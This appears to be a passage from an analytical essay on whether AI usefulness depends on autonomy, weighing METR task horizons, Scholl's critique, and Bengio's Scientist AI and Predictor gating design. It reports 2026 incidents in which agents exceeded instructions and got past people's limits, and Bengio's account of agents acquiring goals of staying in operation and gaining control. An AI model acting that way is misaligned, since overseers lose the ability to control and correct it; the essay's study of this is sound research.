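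Timing might help separate the two directions of causation, because companies need months to turn new revenue into a trained model. But investors also fund compute in advance when they expect better models to sell, so the order of events is less clear.

Useful AIs could also lengthen horizons by doing AI research, but Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out large gains from this because it treats compute as the only bottleneck in improving algorithms. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the original seven, so on Whitfill's model the growth rate of compute should have nearly doubled. But in its study of Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's faster progress and attributed most of it to AI assistance. Useful AIs may therefore be helping to build models with longer horizons.

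None of these loops requires usefulness to depend on autonomy. A company can fund the training of an agent with subscriptions to a chatbot that only gives answers. Horizons and revenue would then rise together even though the customers were paying for a tool.

### What companies chose to build

Horizons also reflect what developers train models to do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning in current models, which reward correct answers to checkable problems, completed tasks that involve acting through software tools, and behaviour that human raters approve of. Companies chose to train models to act, and the trend reflects the results of that choice.

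The evidence lacks a comparison between agents and tools that received the same effort. A company could spend as much on a system that predicts the results of experiments or finds errors in engineers' designs. METR's tasks require an agent to produce a finished result, so even a large improvement in such a system might not lengthen the measured horizon.

Rival companies have all chosen to build agents, which is some evidence that agents are profitable. However, the companies compete for the same customers and investors, so their choices are not independent. Their agreement is also weak evidence that hard problems require agents, because companies might prefer agents that are easier to sell even if an equally capable tool could solve the same problems.

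### What a horizon leaves out

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability (how well an agent does on benchmarks) from autonomy (how far it acts without the user's involvement). It adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent asks for. By these definitions, a task horizon measures capability.

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that time horizons measure agency even indirectly. He proposes testing the measure on people, the only decent agents we have been able to study, and cannot see how it would describe what made Newton or Watt so productive. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Scholl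 argues that tasks can be difficult in physical, computational, social or scientific ways, and that no common unit of time covers them all.

His other main objection is about which tasks get into a benchmark. For a program to score a task, somebody must already know what counts as a solution. Such problems tend to be easier than problems where nobody knows what an answer would look like, and developers can train models on the scoring rule. Scores would therefore overstate what AIs can do on other tasks. He compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict when people will reach the Moon.

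Readers made several good replies. One argued that AIs may have different limits from people, so a measure that fails to distinguish Newton from his contemporaries could still distinguish one AI from another. For example, working memory limits human thought, but measuring it would probably tell us little about a species with a vastly larger memory. Another compared the horizon trend to the scaling laws of language models, which predict useful results although nobody derived them from first principles. A reader who co-wrote METR's original paper pointed to its checks on messier tasks. Scholl corrected his description of those checks but still thought they were too narrow to support forecasts of world-transforming abilities.

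Scholl wrote when METR's longest published horizon was a little over two hours, and his examples of AIs failing at simple computer tasks are now out of date. His point about checkable tasks has held up better, since METR found models weaker on work that needs judgment. Scholl also allows that a strange measure can predict well, as abstract puzzles do for human intelligence. Those who replied defend horizons as a way to forecast performance on similar tasks, and horizons can do that without measuring agency. But if they don't measure agency, neither fast nor slow growth in horizons can show whether usefulness requires it.

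The difference between difficulty and agency is crucial to the claim about wanting, because making fewer mistakes lengthens an agent's task horizon without making it more persistent. The software around the model can also make it persist by prompting it to plan, check the result and try again.

### The competition claim

Some of the best support for the claim that agents will win the market comes from people who don't want them to. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that profit and national security drive the development of powerful AI, and that competition between companies and countries is selecting for more autonomous systems. They propose an alternative to agents, but they think only global coordination can solve the underlying problem. In CBS News' interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*,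 Bengio went further and called for companies to stop developing ever more capable AI. He doesn't seem to expect customers to choose the safer product on their own.

Users also give reasons for wanting to supervise agents less. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that watching an agent too closely turns the user from someone who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". This is a user's experience of the cost of human review that Branwen describes. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents, since customers will pay for more of a job if they can hand over all of it.

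But a customer who pays for an agent's work is not necessarily paying for its autonomy. Someone who buys a finished program from an agent that stopped ten times for approval may even have valued the stops. In the same study, 70.1% of survey participants said they look closely at permissions. Sales to such customers rise as models improve, whether or not the customers let the agents do more on their own.

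Developers' use of Claude Code fits this reading, because the median turn length barely changed in 2026 while horizons and AI revenue grew rapidly. If most of the added value had needed more autonomy, typical turns should have grown longer. But median turn length doesn't reflect how many agents people run at once, and that number rose steeply among OpenAI's researchers.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports an experiment in which identity administrators used an AI agent to manage the rules that decide who may log in to a company's systems. Their accuracy rose by 48% on average and by over 200% on one task. The study suggests that the administrators let the agent do the searching while they checked and decided. No group had the agent make the changes alone, so the study cannot show whether removing the administrators would have added or reduced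 value.

This evidence supports the competition claim most strongly for work where checking is slow or a program can do it, which increasingly includes routine software work. Whether the whole market will follow depends on how much work is like this. The horizon trend doesn't show how much is, because METR chose its original tasks to be checkable.

### The capability claim

Scientific research is a demanding test of whether hard problems need autonomous planning. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argues that AI has to form hypotheses, test them in experiments and revise them, reasoning over days to months and learning from sparse, delayed and noisy results. A system that reads the literature and answers one question cannot do this. Merali's trial supports the same conclusion, since chatbot advice helped people much more with analysis than with work spread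 over several programs.

However, closing the loop does not require the AI to choose every action. In Zitnik's proposal, scientists decide which experiments to pursue while the AI compares hypotheses with the accumulating results. Waiting for the scientists adds little delay when experiments are slow. If an experiment takes two weeks and a scientist spends a day choosing it, removing the scientist shortens the cycle by only 7%, from 15 days to 14. In mathematics and program search, methods that generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. A person could not approve every candidate, but a program can check them inside a closed system that takes no action in the world. In both cases, the AI can work on hard problems with little freedom of action.

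Bengio's Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for separating intelligence from agency. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a system with a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. They want scientists to use it for research, companies to use it as a check on agents, and AI developers to use it in building safer successors. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the system. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

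Their answer to Branwen's argument that agents learn faster by choosing their own data is that a system can judge how informative an experiment would be without wanting to run it. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, so its result gives an average of 0.53 bits of information about which is true. A second experiment, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, gives 0.03 bits. A predictor that calculates these figures has done the valuable part of active learning, and a scientist can then run the more informative experiment.

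*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal design, whose central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true given the evidence. In the training data, developers separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. They also never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. For example, it can predict that a forecast would cause a bank run, but its training gives it no reason to cause or prevent one.

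Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 when the answer is withheld and 3 in 1,000 when it is released, the odds triple and their natural logarithm rises by about 1.1. If the limit on that rise is 1, the code withholds the answer. The same check can apply to actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and other software compares them with safety thresholds before allowing the installation.

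The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* · *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training begins, in any group with similar training scores, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, which requires the Predictor to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

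Errors in a neural network are not independent, though, and a single blind spot could produce thousands of them. The paper does not assume independence, and it acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises. In practice, nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly. The paper leaves empirical validation, and safety cases for agents built on the Predictor, to future work.

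Its reply to the worry that agents would outcompete such a system matters most for coupling. Bengio and colleagues accept that the overall system may have to search, use tools and run operations, but they assign those actions to separate, auditable code or to people. The system as a whole can therefore be an agent even though its most intelligent part is not. This would weaken the capability claim as a claim about intelligence, but Bengio and colleagues concede part of what critics of tool AI have said about usefulness, because something has to act. The 2025 paper also concedes that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal and reporting the result of each step.

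The proposal is not evidence that tools can match agents until someone builds a tool that does. Bengio has said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him saying that the aim is to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. For now, the horizon trend shows that agents can be very capable, but we have no comparable evidence of what an equally expensive tool could do.

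### The wanting claim

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded their instructions and got past limits that people had set. These incidents show that capable agents can behave as the wanting claim predicts, but they don't show that longer task horizons cause this behavior.

Bengio's explanation of such behaviour offers a mechanism for the claim. After reinforcement learning ends, the system keeps acting as if the rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control over its circumstances would help with almost any goal, so these can become goals even though nobody set them. A larger model trained for longer is also better at finding ways to get whatever training rewarded. Bengio therefore expects the misbehaviour to get worse as capabilities improve, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

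That last condition is also the best argument against the strong form of the claim. If the cause is rewarding results in the world, then a long horizon and the tendency to push past limits come from the same kind of training, and a developer might be able to get one without the other. Bengio says the outcome is not inevitable. Soares would reply that any training that can produce reliable success on long tasks must also produce persistence. But his argument is about obstacles in general, and an AI that keeps trying after a failed test won't necessarily keep trying after a refusal.

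To judge whether the trend shows coupling, researchers need to compare the rate of incidents across models with different horizons. One such rate is the share of tasks with a deliberate limit in which the agent breaks that limit. A growing number of incidents would not settle the question, because agents are also doing far more work. At OpenAI, agent running time per researcher rose about elevenfold between May and October, so incidents there would have risen at least as much even at a constant hourly rate.

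Even that rate mixes ability with inclination, because a weak model may respect a restriction only when it cannot find a way around it. To separate the two, researchers could tell every model exactly how to get past the restriction and also that it must not. If models with 16-hour horizons then violated the restriction more often than models with one-hour horizons, that would support the claim about wanting. If the rates were equal, the extra violations in ordinary use would come from stronger models finding more opportunities. That would still be dangerous, but it would call more for better security than for shorter horizons.

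### Studies that could settle more

Records of ordinary use cannot show how much autonomy contributes to usefulness, because people choose how much autonomy to grant, and the survey for *Hedwig* found that their choice varies with the work. If engineers give agents more freedom on work they expect to go well, those agents will look better than supervised ones even if the freedom makes no difference.

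Researchers could remove this bias by giving the same model the same kinds of task and assigning its permissions at random. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording evidence about the work of coding agents, proposes a ladder that would provide suitable groups.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Propose code | Applies every change |
| Assisted edit | Edit files in a workspace | Approves the edits |
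| Verified edit | Edit without approval at each step | Reviews only unverified or contested claims |
| Multi-agent autonomy | Run sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | Audits samples |
| Unattended delivery | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits |

Researchers would then measure the quality of the result and the total human time at each level. If the capability claim is right, results should improve as agents get more freedom, especially on longer tasks. If the competition claim is right, the human time saved should more than make up for any extra mistakes.

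Such a trial would need about 385 tasks at each level, or 1,900 for all five, to detect a rise in success from 40% to 50% with the usual statistical standards. METR's second trial with programmers had a little over 800. Testing whether a ten-point gap between two levels opens up on long tasks but not on short ones would take roughly 3,100 tasks, about four times as many as detecting the gap itself. Researchers would also have to record what people actually did, because someone assigned to "assisted edit" who approves prompts without reading them is working at something close to "verified edit".

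Such a trial would test existing models, which companies have trained to act. A model that does badly when limited to suggestions might do better if its developers had trained it to advise. The trial could therefore show that today's agents become much less useful under restrictions, but it could not prove the general claim that an intelligent system must act to be useful. Proving that would require comparing two models with equal training budgets, one trained to advise and one trained to act.

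A company could measure how much customers value autonomy itself by offering two versions of a product with the same model and usage limits, one that only proposes changes and one that also carries them out. It could choose at random how much extra each customer has to pay for the second version. If 60% of customers accepted at $10 a month, 30% at $40 and 10% at $100, the median customer would value the freedom to act at between $10 and $40 a month. Repeating the offer with a better model would show whether this value rises with the horizon, as the competition claim requires.

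Ordinary price lists don't give this answer, because a more expensive product usually has a better model, higher usage limits and more freedom to act. OpenAI's survey of what researchers would give up to keep their agents doesn't give it either, because it compared having agents with losing them, which combines the value of the model's intelligence with the value of letting it act.

The periods in 2026 when AI companies restricted their own agents are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because staff who had relied on agents lost access to them, or freedom in how they used them, for reasons other than their own preferences. Suppose a team that used agents heavily went from 100 units of output a week to 70, while a team that hardly used them went from 100 to 90 because of other disruption. The restrictions would then have reduced the first team's output by about 20 units a week.

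The meaning of that number depends on the restriction. If a company switched its agents off entirely, the loss measures everything the agents contributed. If it blocked the same model from using tools but let staff keep asking it questions, they could still get its advice, so the loss measures the value of letting the model act. Only the second kind of restriction bears directly on coupling.

Judging whether usefulness and autonomy are coupled requires knowing how much output is lost when agents are restricted, which researchers still treat as an open question. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a study of security in software that people build by conversing with an AI, suggests restricting agents on high-risk tasks while giving them more freedom on routine ones. It calls for studies of whether such measures preserve productivity and whether developers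 find ways around them.

Even careful figures from the 2026 restrictions would be hard to interpret. Companies limited their agents at times of unusual disruption, when staff may have been handling security problems on top of their normal work. Teams may have postponed suitable tasks and caught up later, in which case a study covering only the restricted weeks would exaggerate the loss. A short restriction also gives people little time to change workflows they had built around agents. Over a year they might hire reviewers, divide jobs into smaller pieces or rely more on the model's advice, and so recover some of the lost output.
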